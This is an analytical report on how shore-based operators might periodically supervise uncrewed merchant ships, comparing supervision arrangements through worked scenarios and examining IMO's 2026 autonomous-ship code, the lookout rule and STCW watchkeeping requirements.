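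Testing that directly with even 20 requests at the planned rate would mean following one six-ship workstation for about 3,300 hours, or 139 days around the clock. Researchers could shorten the trial by making requests more frequent, but then they would no longer be testing an operator who is rarely needed.

Periodic checks are also untested against silent faults. In the Newcastle trial, people could have compared the compasses at any moment. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, participants had to notice one event unaided, but it became critical within a minute. Nobody has hidden a slow fault in one of six ships that all appear healthy and measured how many hourly checks an operator needs to find it.

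No trial has followed an operator through months of work with a real unmanned merchant fleet. Such an operator would take over ships from the previous shift, learn which sensors give false alarms, and perhaps start to ignore them. Experience could make the operator better than a volunteer with two hours' training, or more complacent.

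## How does periodic checking compare with other ways of supervising a ship?

No trial has compared the main arrangements directly, so the comparison has to rely on how each one works and on figures from separate studies. The table covers six arrangements. "Alarms alone" is the same as periodic checking but without the scheduled checks. The times and staffing figures are rough, and those for supervision from shore assume a working link to the ship.

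| Arrangement | Who notices a problem | Who acts | Time to act | Typical failure | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct remote control | The operator | The operator | Seconds after noticing, plus a link delay of about two seconds | Lost link, tired operator | Nearly six employees per ship |
| Continuous monitoring of one ship | Automation or the operator | Automation, until the operator takes over | Under a minute if the operator is alert | Fading attention, too much trust | Nearly six employees per ship |
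| Periodic checking with alarms | Automation, or the operator at a check | Automation, until the operator takes over | Minutes after an alarm, hours without one | Fast danger that raises no alarm | About one operator per ship, plus support staff |
| Alarms alone | Automation | Automation, until the operator takes over | Minutes after an alarm, no limit without one | Any silent fault | One or two desks for a large fleet |
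| Periodically unmanned bridge | Automation, or crew who happen to see or hear something | Automation, until the officer returns | A few minutes if awake, perhaps 20 if asleep | Late alarm, slow return | A crew aboard, perhaps with fewer deck officers |
| Full autonomy | Automation | Automation | Seconds, or never | Anything the designers did not foresee | No supervisors, but people to repair and recover the ship |

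Kretschmann and colleagues estimate that staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 5.7 employees, or about one operator per ship if each desk handles six ships. Dropping the scheduled checks would reduce staffing much further. If each of 100 ships alerted an operator once every 1,000 hours and each alert took half an hour to handle, the alerts would fill only 5% of one operator's time. However, nobody would look closely at a ship whose panels showed no problem.

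Full autonomy looks cheaper still, but Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that it suits merchant ships. Owners have to give a ship its orders and may change them mid-voyage. They are also unlikely to leave such a valuable asset unsupervised, and the law will still require a captain with some control over it. Full autonomy would be simpler in that the automation would never have to hand over to a person, but its designers would have to prove that it could handle every situation.

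### A fishing boat that the sensors miss

Suppose the small boat from the earlier timing example is a fishing boat, and this time the automation never detects it. No alarm sounds, and someone has five minutes to notice the boat before the ship has to turn.

A person ashore may spot a boat that the software fails to recognise in the camera picture, but can't see one hidden by spray on the lens. Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) point out in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* that remote operators rely largely on the same data as the automation. Operators can therefore help only when they receive information that they can interpret and the software can't.

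If the camera does show the boat, an operator steering by direct remote control has a fair chance of seeing it, because steering requires looking ahead. The operator could still miss it. In the eye-tracking trial with three ships, most participants favoured the map, which would not show this boat. An operator who continuously monitors one ship has the same picture and the same five minutes, but less reason to study the water.

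Periodic checking leaves the outcome mostly to luck. If the operator spends ten minutes of every hour on the ship, the check overlaps with the five minutes 25% of the time and covers all of them only 8% of the time. Even then, the operator may be reading the engine page. Scheduled checks would therefore prevent at most a quarter of these collisions, and probably far fewer.

If the sensors miss a boat, a ship supervised only by alarms holds its course because nobody looks, and so does a fully autonomous ship. A ship with a periodically unmanned bridge also holds its course unless the officer happens to glance at a portable display at the right moment. Lehtovaara and Tervo would reduce this danger by requiring at least two independent means of detection, so that a boat would go undetected only if all of them missed it.

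Lehtovaara and Tervo also calculate that radar with a range of 96 nautical miles could give three hours and 12 minutes of warning when two ships approach each other at 15 knots each. This is optimistic, because the curve of the Earth hides ships at that distance. An antenna 40 metres above the water can't detect a ship 40 metres high beyond about 28 nautical miles, which leaves just under an hour, and it would detect a low fishing boat even later.

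The fishing crew may also radio a warning. In the design that Øie and colleagues studied, the ship alerts the operator to any unusual radio message, so a call from the boat could bring in a person even when no check is due. A fully autonomous ship would have to interpret the call without human help.

Having people aboard makes a large difference after a collision. A big ship may barely shake when it hits a small boat. Øie and colleagues list the danger that a remote operator can't tell how serious the impact was and so doesn't call the rescue services. A crew might hear the impact, see people in the water and launch a boat.

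### A slow cooling-water leak

Suppose an engine loses cooling water through a small crack. In this invented example, the tank starts full and its level falls by one percentage point an hour. An alarm goes off at 50%, after 50 hours, and the engine has to stop at 20%, after 80 hours.

A remote operator who is busy steering has little reason to open the engine page. An operator who monitors a single ship continuously can watch the level, but it falls by only eight points in an eight-hour shift, and the next operator may assume the lower level is normal.

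A daily check that compares the level with yesterday's should do better, because a fall of 24 points is hard to overlook. At least two checks take place before the alarm, so even if each had only a 50% chance of revealing the leak, the operator would find it before the alarm at least three times out of four. An operator on continuous watch could make the same comparison, so the benefit comes from routinely comparing levels rather than from looking less often.

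With alarms alone, the operator learns of the leak after 50 hours and has 30 hours left. A ship at 16 knots covers 480 nautical miles in that time, which may be enough to reach a port. But if the level sensor is stuck, the first warning may be a rising engine temperature shortly before the engine has to stop. A fully autonomous ship with the same sensor faces the same danger.

The ship with the periodically unmanned bridge copes best with a leak, because its engineers are still aboard. One of them may find a wet patch on a morning round and fit a clamp. On an unmanned ship, finding the leak early gives the operator time to slow down or divert, but nobody can repair the crack until the ship reaches port.

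Software that tracked the water level could detect the trend within hours, without relying on anyone to remember to check. The leak is therefore a weaker argument for human checks than it seems. People are more useful for catching faults that nobody thought to program for, such as two readings that are each normal but make no sense together.

### Where periodic checking does better and worse

Periodic checking suits slow problems better than continuous monitoring of one ship does. A short inspection requires less sustained attention, and the gap between checks makes a gradual change easier to see. An operator who checks several similar ships can also compare them. If five engines run at one temperature and the sixth runs hotter in the same conditions, the operator has a clue that someone watching a single ship would not.

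Periodic checking works less well when a danger develops quickly and raises no alarm, as with the fishing boat, and just after an alarm, when the operator still has to catch up on the situation.

How much safety an owner gives up by switching to periodic checks depends on how well continuous monitoring works. In the Newcastle simulator trial, only 15% of the seafarers noticed a drifting compass before the alarm, even though they were on watch throughout. For a fault like that, a good hourly check might be just as safe. Noticing a boat in plain view is a different task, and the trial doesn't show how many people would miss one.

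### The SAFEMASS study

Øie and colleagues examined these problems in SAFEMASS, a study the European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned from the classification society DNV GL, now DNV. They imagined three identical 80-metre container ships sailing without crew between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark, a five-hour crossing through heavy traffic. One bridge operator and one engine operator would supervise all three ships from shore.

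The study calls this concept A2-B0, where B0 means that no qualified operators are aboard. Lehtovaara and Tervo instead use B0 for an empty bridge on a crewed ship.

The automation in this concept acts without operator approval. It can't always detect when it is performing badly, and in those cases it continues unless an operator intervenes. Such a ship needs continuous attention under Rødseth and Wennersberg's timing condition, and one bridge operator can't give that to three ships. The study's main concern therefore follows almost directly from its starting assumptions.

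Eight people, five of them from DNV GL, met for two days in October 2019 to look for hazards. The researchers used 45 of the 50 entries in the group's log to build a fault tree for a collision, a diagram that traces the accident back to combinations of smaller failures. The study identifies its main concerns but does not estimate probabilities or rank the hazards numerically, because the researchers had no valid data and did not think expert guesses would be reliable.

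The most prominent concern is a silent fault in which the automation misses an object. The automation must detect an object before it can analyse the situation, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out, so a missed detection undermines all three steps. Misclassification is a related concern.

Øie and colleagues also worry about alarms that leave the operator with an almost impossible task. For example, the radar may pick up a weak echo in high seas and then lose it, so the operator has to search a large area of rough water by camera. The worst case is when the automation plans the correct turn but fails to carry it out. The operator then has the least time and the most to do, and has to work out where every nearby vessel is going before steering.

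The other main concern is the control centre. A ship in trouble can take up the operators' attention and leave the other two with little supervision. A power cut or a sudden illness could affect supervision of the whole fleet. The researchers think that ordinary absences, such as lunch and toilet breaks, are far more likely than a fire or an evacuation to leave a desk empty.

They propose four groups of controls:

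- **Navigation:** several independent kinds of sensor that test themselves and compare results, with thorough software tests after every update
- **Operator response:** ranked alarms, a display of the whole fleet, and regular practice in steering by hand, possibly during normal voyages
- **Control centre:** backup power, a second workstation elsewhere, a colleague on call, and a motion sensor that raises an alarm if the operator falls asleep or leaves
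- **Fallback:** a fallback state for every critical failure, and possibly a button that sends the whole fleet into one

The study's summary and its detailed list differ on the fourth group. According to the summary, a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a fallback state too. In the detailed list, this is only an option for designers to consider for times when the operators are busy with one ship. The milder version seems wiser, because stopping two ships that are working normally in heavy traffic could create two new dangers.

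The researchers also want routines for deciding when operators should supervise actively, but they don't propose an interval between checks. They conclude that a fleet constantly in dense traffic may need more continuous supervision, while in quiet waters operators can concentrate on the ships that most need help. Their study used a short, busy crossing, so it is a poor test of periodic checking in mid-ocean.

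### How the usual scales treat attention

A shipowner can use one of several autonomy scales to describe these arrangements to a regulator, but most of the scales don't measure how often a person checks the ship. The best known is a list of ten levels that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978.

| Scale | What it mainly grades | Where periodic checking from shore fits |
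|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | Who chooses an action, and what the computer tells the person | Roughly levels 7 to 9 |
| IMO's four degrees | Automation, and whether seafarers are aboard | Between remote control without seafarers (3) and full autonomy (4) |
| ISO vocabulary's four control modes | How directly a person controls the ship | Monitoring, until the operator intervenes |
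| Lloyd's Register's seven levels | How the operator and automation share decisions | Towards the automated end |
| DNV's five levels for navigation | How the operator and automation share decisions | Towards the automated end |

At Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 it decides what to tell the person. A periodically checked ship does all three. It sends routine reports, supplies more data when the operator opens a page, and decides when to raise an alarm. The levels describe who starts an exchange of information but not how often exchanges happen.

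IMO's degrees of autonomy don't distinguish periodic checks from continuous monitoring either. Zhang and colleagues note that people would still support and monitor a ship even at the fourth degree, full autonomy. An operator could do this continuously or once a day without changing the degree. The ISO vocabulary separates monitoring from strategic, tactical and direct control, but its "monitoring" covers both a constant watch and an hourly check.

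Øie and colleagues came closer with four classes adapted from a draft of the ISO vocabulary: no monitoring, an operator who is available but perhaps away from the desk, discontinuous monitoring, and full monitoring. In discontinuous monitoring, the operator stays at or near the desk but may stop watching for a short period. MUNIN's hourly round would probably belong there, although 50 minutes without watching is long for a "short period".

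The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society, grades functions by how continuously someone must supervise them. Its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) distinguish continuous supervision, periodic supervision at set intervals, and supervision only as needed. Codes OP1 to OP3 denote these levels for people aboard and RO1 to RO3 for people elsewhere, so RO2 means periodic supervision from a remote location. The society's *List of ABS Notations and Symbols*, issued in June 2026, still contains all six codes.

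Under RO2, the company operating the ship chooses the interval between checks and documents it, along with how it will ensure that someone carries out the supervision. The remote station must stay staffed throughout the designated periods of operation, even if the operator there checks a particular function only occasionally.

The society assigns a risk category by combining the supervision grade with the consequences of a failure. The categories for an autonomous function on a ship with no operator aboard are as follows.

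| If the function fails | Continuous supervision | Periodic supervision | Supervision as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Danger could develop eventually | Medium | High | High |
| Danger could develop immediately | High | High | High |

In this table, periodic supervision never has a lower risk category than supervision as needed. The owner therefore gets no credit for scheduled checks, although they are the only human defence against faults that raise no alarm. Steering belongs in the bottom row, where even continuous supervision doesn't change the risk category. The scheme also doesn't amount to approval of unmanned ships, which the American Bureau of Shipping considers case by case.

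### Does autonomy have levels?

Rødseth and Wennersberg reject scales of autonomy because they think a function either can or can't run without human attention. They add that Sheridan and Verplank's lower levels describe ways for a person to use a computer while staying in charge, so calling them levels of autonomy is misleading. Moving the crew ashore changes how long people need to respond, but not how autonomous the automation is.

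They accept that somebody could find nothing fundamentally new in their scheme, since its three modes look rather like a scale from human control to automation that needs no attention. They defend the modes on practical grounds, saying that in their experience of assessing risk, the modes make it clearer what the automation and the operator each have to do. Øie and colleagues reach a partly similar conclusion, recommending that designers divide the work function by function instead of assigning a level to the whole ship.

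The best reply comes from an earlier paper by Rødseth (2018, in Lee and Rødseth), where he argued that different purposes need different scales. A psychologist studying workload, for example, needs finer distinctions than an engineer describing a ship in general terms. He then proposed five degrees of automation, based on whether a person needs to be at the controls. The lowest covers levels 1 to 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which all require someone at the controls, and the highest covers levels 7 to 10, which do not.

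A yes-or-no definition also leaves out information that an owner needs. Two ships may both be able to sail without attention for the next hour, but one may need help every day and the other every six weeks, so they require very different numbers of operators. Trust is also a matter of degree, because it depends on how often the automation fails silently.

Rødseth and Wennersberg's test is the right one for an operator deciding whether to leave the desk now. A graded scale is more useful for planning a control centre, provided it is based on something measurable, such as the longest time between checks.

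### Why a driverless taxi is an easier case

Driverless taxis are supervised in a way close to alarms alone. The car drives itself and requests help when it meets a situation it can't resolve, such as a blocked street. A remote operator then looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a route, but the car still does the driving.

BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow driverless vehicles on predefined routes, separates remote monitoring from remote assistance. It also covers remote driving, but only under very limited conditions. A shore centre may need all three, since an operator can check a ship (monitoring), send it a new plan (assistance) or steer it (driving).

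In 2018, Rødseth distinguished ships from cars partly by assuming that a car would have someone inside who could take over and would normally have no remote centre. That assumption does not hold for driverless taxis, but they can still stop much more easily than a ship. A car braking firmly from 50 kilometres an hour stops in about 20 metres and three seconds once the brakes are on. If a 200-metre ship travelling at 16 knots needs ten times its length to stop, it covers two kilometres in about eight minutes.

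A stopped car also stays where it is, while a ship drifts with the wind and current. Stopping can be dangerous for a car too, for example on a level crossing, but on most streets it gives the remote assistant time to think. A taxi that waits two minutes for a free assistant may only hold up traffic, whereas a ship at 16 knots travels about half a nautical mile in that time.

Ships therefore need a wider choice of fallback states. Examples from Øie and colleagues include sailing to a safe place on reduced power, dropping an emergency anchor, and deliberately running the ship aground (controlled beaching). They expect a ship in congested waters to have at least two options at any time.

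Remote assistance has the same weakness as alarms alone, because a car that has failed to detect a cyclist will not request help on that account. However, a taxi company can send somebody to a stranded car fairly quickly, while a ship in mid-ocean may wait days for a tug.

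## Do the rules allow it?

IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships sets no maximum interval between human checks and no limit on the number of ships per operator, and it doesn't mention periodic checking. An owner who wants to use periodic checks would have to persuade the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, that these checks satisfy the code's more general clauses. Two older treaties, on collisions and on watchkeeping, are bigger obstacles, and the code can't change them because it is voluntary.

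### What the code covers

IMO adopted the code as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS and the centres that operate them remotely. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. Governments may also apply it, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume).

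The code applies only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. It covers individual functions as well as whole ships, so a fully crewed ship with an empty bridge could come under it because of its automatic navigation. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Almost every clause uses the word "should", but the ship must still comply with SOLAS, the collision regulations and the law of the sea.

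### How a ship gets approved

Approval under IMO's code has five steps, some of which can overlap. The applicant first writes a concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do, where, and how people will be involved. The flag state then reviews the preliminary design, a risk assessment and a test plan. The third step is testing, during which a provisional certificate lets the ship operate for a set period in a set area. Simulations can support full-scale tests but can't replace them. The fourth step is final approval, and the fifth is operation. Any change to the concept once the ship is operating reopens the relevant part of the risk assessment.

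An approved ship carries a safety certificate, and its shore centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each ship also needs its own document setting out the centre's minimum staff.

An owner would most naturally record the interval between checks in the concept of operations, which must state who or what supervises each function in each phase of the voyage. The form attached to the ship's certificate has a column for this. The owner could write "remote operator, every 60 minutes" for the ocean crossing and "continuous" for the approach to port, but the form doesn't require an interval. A separate task allocation summary should allow the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload, but the code sets no limit on that workload.

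The annexes set no limit either. The closest they come is an example restriction on nearby traffic, "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", which gives no value for X. The code does set a minimum of 30 days for keeping operating data. Annual surveys can include operating records, so a surveyor could check whether operators had made their rounds. But if the owner kept only the minimum, the surveyor would see just the last 30 days.

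### Attention or readiness?

These are the clauses in IMO's code that matter most for periodic checking.

| Clause | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| 5.9.4 | A plan for watchkeeping and other tasks at a centre with several ships, approved by every flag state concerned |
| 6.4.2 | A possible review of the approval when a centre with one ship adds a second |
| 8.7.2 | Operators who are always able and prepared to take over from the automation |
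| 8.7.4 | Ample time and enough information for operators to establish situation awareness |
| 13.3.9 | A master who receives alerts, and can manage them, at all times |
| 14.3 | An appropriate and effective watch, with duties designed to keep people attentive |
| 16.4.2 | A navigation system that continuously monitors and analyses the situation |

The code can be read as requiring only machines to monitor continuously. The navigation system has to do so. The system that monitors the ship's stability has to allow continuous supervision, but either a human operator or an independent supervising function can provide it. The code defines an "agent" as something that performs or supervises control actions, and this includes software. For people, the code mostly lists things they should be able to do, such as understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it.

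Clause 8.7.4 is the best evidence for this reading. An operator who has been watching a ship all along doesn't need time to establish situation awareness. The clause might simply refer to an operator starting a shift, but other clauses already cover handovers of a watch and of command. The drafters therefore seem to have expected the automation to alert operators who were attending to something else. On this reading, "ample time" is a loose version of Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition that the automation's warning must come early enough for even the slowest operator.

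The opposite reading starts from the word "watch", which on a ship means that somebody is on duty throughout. An operator who looks in for ten minutes an hour is not obviously keeping one. Clause 8.7.2 also says that operators should be able to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". An operator who last looked at the ship 50 minutes ago can't do that in the first seconds after an alarm. And if operators must *always* be prepared, they can probably never safely lose track of the ship.

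The first reading fits the text better, because someone can be prepared without paying attention. A doctor on call, for example, is ready to come but isn't watching the patient. Still, the second reading points to a real staffing constraint. An operator who is steering one ship can't take over another, so a centre that relies on periodic checks needs a colleague who is free to step in.

Either side could cite the attentiveness clause. A flag state might object that periodic checking makes operators inattentive by design. The owner could reply that short checks with breaks between them keep operators more attentive than continuous watching does. The owner would need evidence for this, which the simulator trials so far don't provide.

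It is less clear whether the code requires any scheduled checks. Since software is allowed to supervise, an owner could propose relying on alarms alone. To refuse, a flag state could argue that a watch is "effective" only if it can catch faults that the automation doesn't report. That interpretation is sensible, but the code doesn't state it explicitly.

IMO has postponed part of this question. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee considered a Saudi proposal to include the interaction between people and automation in the code, but agreed to take this up in a later trial period instead.

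### One master for many ships

Under IMO's code, each ship has only one master at a time, but nothing prevents one person from being master of several ships. MUNIN's plan had one captain for every 30 ships. That captain would have to receive alerts from all of them, day and night. Several people may serve as master in turn during a voyage, so a centre could change masters with each shift.

Emergencies are harder to reconcile with this plan. Under the code, when an emergency alarm goes off, "dedicated human operators, including the master," should be able to take control until the emergency is over. One master can't be dedicated to two ships at once. The centre could transfer one ship to another master, but the code also calls for enough time for the new master to become familiar with the ship, which an emergency may not allow. A flag state that took these clauses seriously would probably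 require a second master on call or fewer ships per master.

It is also unclear how much of the master's work the operators may do. According to IMO's report on the May session, the committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

The clauses on alerts suggest that the drafters expected operators to divide their attention among several ships. A workstation that displays alerts from several ships should sort them by ship and be able to pass some ships' alerts to another workstation. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, which would help a centre notice when a storm or satellite failure affects its fleet.

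The review mentioned in clause 6.4.2 would suit an owner who adds ships one at a time, as Massterly did before the code took effect. But the clause says only that a review "may be necessary", and it doesn't mention a centre that doubles the interval between checks while keeping the same number of ships. That change should trigger a new assessment if the approved concept of operations includes the interval, so flag states have good reason to insist that it does.

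### Can software keep a lookout?

Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires every ship to keep a lookout by sight and hearing at all times, and clause 16.2 of IMO's code confirms that this applies to autonomous ships. The regulations let a flag state vary the lights, shapes and sound signals of specially built ships, but contain no similar exemption for the lookout.

The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether a person may keep the lookout through cameras and microphones. On a narrow reading, sight and hearing are the senses of someone on the spot, and electronic equipment can only supplement them because the rule requires other available means "as well as" these senses. On a broader reading, the duty falls on the vessel, and since the rule doesn't specify where the person must be, a remote lookout is acceptable if it allows a full judgement of the situation.

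National practice for small craft favours the broader reading. *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, covers unmanned vessels operated remotely. Britain could hardly certify such vessels if a lookout had to be on board. However, the guidance defines a control position as one that is "manned whilst the vessel is underway", so it supports remote control and continuous monitoring far more than periodic checks.

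The harder question for periodic checking is whether software can keep the lookout by itself. The lookout rule applies at all times, but between checks no person is watching or listening. A ship checked hourly therefore complies only if its software counts as a lookout.

The case for accepting software is that it can use several kinds of sensor at once and won't fall asleep the way *NCL Salten*'s officer did. Under clause 16.4.2, the navigation system should perceive its surroundings, process what it perceives and predict what will happen, which is close to what a lookout does. The drafters evidently thought a system could do much of this work.

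The argument against periodic checks is that a full appraisal of the situation includes understanding what things mean. Software that mistakes a swimmer for a buoy has detected an object but hasn't appraised the situation. Clause 16.4.2 doesn't settle the question, because a voluntary code can't reinterpret a binding treaty.

The broader reading is convincing when a qualified person is watching the camera feed, but much weaker when nobody is, because the owner then has to show that the software's appraisal is good enough in those waters and conditions. Even a flag state's approval might not protect the owner after a collision, since a court could decide for itself whether the lookout was proper. Leite Neves da Luz notes that the code creates no rules on liability, though how authorities apply it may influence what the industry comes to regard as reasonable.

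### Is the control centre part of the bridge?

The 1978 convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW) sets the international rules on watchkeeping. It requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present at all times on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. The rule for engineers is looser. They must be immediately available and on call, but need to be in the engine room only when required.

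IMO was slow to examine what this means for autonomous ships. When its working group reviewed the existing treaties, it noted that nobody had analysed STCW's chapter on watchkeeping (*Report of the MASS Working Group*, 2021). The group acknowledged that the position of the bridge watchkeeper might be seen as a gap.

MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reports that by 2023 the working group had agreed that STCW applies to seafarers aboard an autonomous ship but not to masters and operators ashore. The group also agreed that the new code would have to cover the training of people ashore, using STCW as a basis.

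Under clause 14.1.3 of the final code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules can also apply to remote operators. According to IMO's report on the May session, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. It wanted to wait for the trial period and warned against changing the mandatory rules on bridge watchkeeping, but the working group kept the clause.

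Treating the centre as part of the bridge helps continuous monitoring more than periodic checking. An operator there could lawfully keep watch without being aboard, but would also have to be present at all times, and it is unclear whether one person at a desk can be present on six bridges at once. Periodic checks of machinery fit the convention more easily, because it already allows engineers to be on call.

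A flag state could instead follow the 2023 position and treat STCW as not applying to people ashore. An unmanned ship would then have no seafarers for the convention to cover, leaving only the code's own watchkeeping clause. This is the easier legal route to periodic checking, but it depends on other countries accepting that the convention's watchkeeping duties do not apply to a ship without a crew.

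### Crew aboard, bridge empty

The law is in one respect stricter for a periodically unmanned bridge than for an empty ship, because STCW applies to the seafarers aboard. It requires the officer on watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated location, and an officer asleep in a cabin is in neither. The convention lets a flag state authorise trials of automated systems for a limited period, which would cover an experiment but not permanent use.

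A shore centre might fill the gap. IMO's code allows crew and remote operators to share watchkeeping if the lines of authority are clear. If the flag state treated the centre as directly associated with the bridge, a remote operator could keep the watch while the officers slept. MUNIN's "ship sitting" would fit this model. The Korean ore carrier study mentions no operator ashore, so the arrangement it describes would need another solution.

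The master could not move ashore, however, so an owner could not save the master's wages by leaving the bridge empty. Under clause 14.2.1.12, the master should be on the ship if there are "crew or persons on board". The remote operator would therefore work under a master on the ship, who might be asleep but would still have to receive every alert meant for the master.

The clause also affects a ship that crosses the ocean unmanned. When MUNIN's coastal crew boarded near port, command would have to pass from a master ashore to one on the ship, with enough time for the new master to understand the situation. Ideally, the crew would board well before the ship reached difficult waters.

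Taken literally, the words "or persons" mean that if an unmanned ship picks up survivors from a sinking yacht, the master should be physically present, which is impossible in mid-ocean. The drafters can't have meant this, because the chapter on search and rescue expects survivors to communicate with the shore centre. Repair teams would raise a less extreme version of the problem more often. A flag state would have to decide whether two technicians visiting a ship at anchor need a master with them.

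### Who may be a remote operator?

Under IMO's code, remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those STCW requires for their level of responsibility, so doing well in a simulator is not enough. They also need training in remote operation, must become familiar with each ship they work on, and should take part in its drills.

European plans are similar. EMSA would require remote navigators and engineers to hold an STCW certificate before they start their additional training. System administrators would have different requirements. A senior navigator could supervise a fleet or take direct control of one ship. EMSA's *CMOROC Appendix E* (2023) sets out competence tables for these jobs.

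Britain's rules are less settled. In its guidance on unmanned workboats, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency tells owners what to consider when judging a remote operator's competence, and says it is still working on national standards for certification and training.

One clause in IMO's code could make the loss of skill worse. It lets flag states count experience in a remote centre as equivalent to time at sea when an operator renews a certificate. This is convenient for people who want to stay ashore, but someone who has spent five years mostly checking ships that were running normally might renew a certificate without having handled a ship in bad weather. A flag state could prevent this by also requiring regular simulator tests.

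### Two critics

Shani Friedman, a specialist in the law of the sea, doubts that the code is consistent. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) was based on a draft because the final text was not yet public. The draft defined autonomous functions as working without human intervention, but also required human oversight and a minimum crew. Friedman asks whether any function could then be completely autonomous in practice.

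The final text resolves much of this objection. Equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine its own actions "under specified conditions". A person can have the power to step in without taking part in every decision. The manning rules also don't require anyone aboard, because the minimum staff may consist of crew, remote operators or both. The objection still holds in that people must always be prepared to take over, so the whole ship can never be left entirely to itself.

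Friedman also finds it unclear whether a shore centre must have human operators or could run automatically, which is the critique's most important point for periodic checking. The final code defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires a human master, so an empty centre would not comply. But software in the centre could still do most of the supervising, and the code doesn't specify how much people must do.

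A third criticism concerns the law of the sea. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's coastal waters, but they can lose it by collecting information that harms that country's security. Friedman worries that an autonomous ship's sensors might do this unintentionally. The code does not directly address this. The resolution adopting it urges governments to facilitate these ships' operation, but only if the ships comply with the code and with any additional measures needed for safety in each country's waters. A coastal state might cite this condition to demand continuous monitoring near its shores, even if the flag state had approved hourly checks.

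Friedman adds that the law of the sea defines pollution as something humans do, so a spill that software causes might fall outside the definition. This problem seems less serious, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people decide to build the ship and send it to sea.

Leite Neves da Luz, who analysed the code's final text, thinks the main danger is a "capability gap", where the code makes it clear who is responsible but that person may lack the information, time, authority or means to do the job. He argues that merely receiving or confirming a system's reports doesn't count as human oversight. By that standard, an operator who clicks through six green dashboards every hour would not be providing oversight, even if the log showed that every check was done.

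The code partly addresses his concern. It calls for accurate and timely information, a simple override that works independently of the system it controls, and enough logged data to reconstruct what happened. But these are mostly equipment requirements. It is much easier for a flag state to verify that an override button works than to verify that an operator who has been busy with another ship will know when to press it.

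He also points to the duty to help people in distress, which the law of the sea requires every flag state to impose on its masters. The code calls for each ship to have a rescue plan and rescue equipment that survivors can use without a crew. With periodic checks, a distress call could reach the master as an alert, but somebody waving from a life raft without a radio might go unnoticed unless the software recognised the raft.

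### The path to binding rules

The code will remain voluntary for several years. IMO (2026) expects to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations found these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's report on the May session. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it.

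Before then, governments are supposed to gather evidence in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed in May to hold one, but the working group ran out of time to design it. South Korea has proposed a three-stage plan, modelled on the one IMO used for its ballast water convention. Japan wants a standard feedback form. One Sea, an industry association, wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations asked for more attention to countries with little technical expertise, and the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs.

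Leite Neves da Luz argues that counting voyages without accidents is not enough for the phase. He would also test handovers between centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the automation under time pressure. He does not propose testing how long an operator can safely go without checking a ship that is working normally.

As of early December, the committee's next decisions were due at its 112th session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The draft instructions for its working group include designing the experience-building phase, specifying a database for the results and writing a reporting template. The template will determine which data governments collect, but the draft instructions don't mention the interval between human checks.
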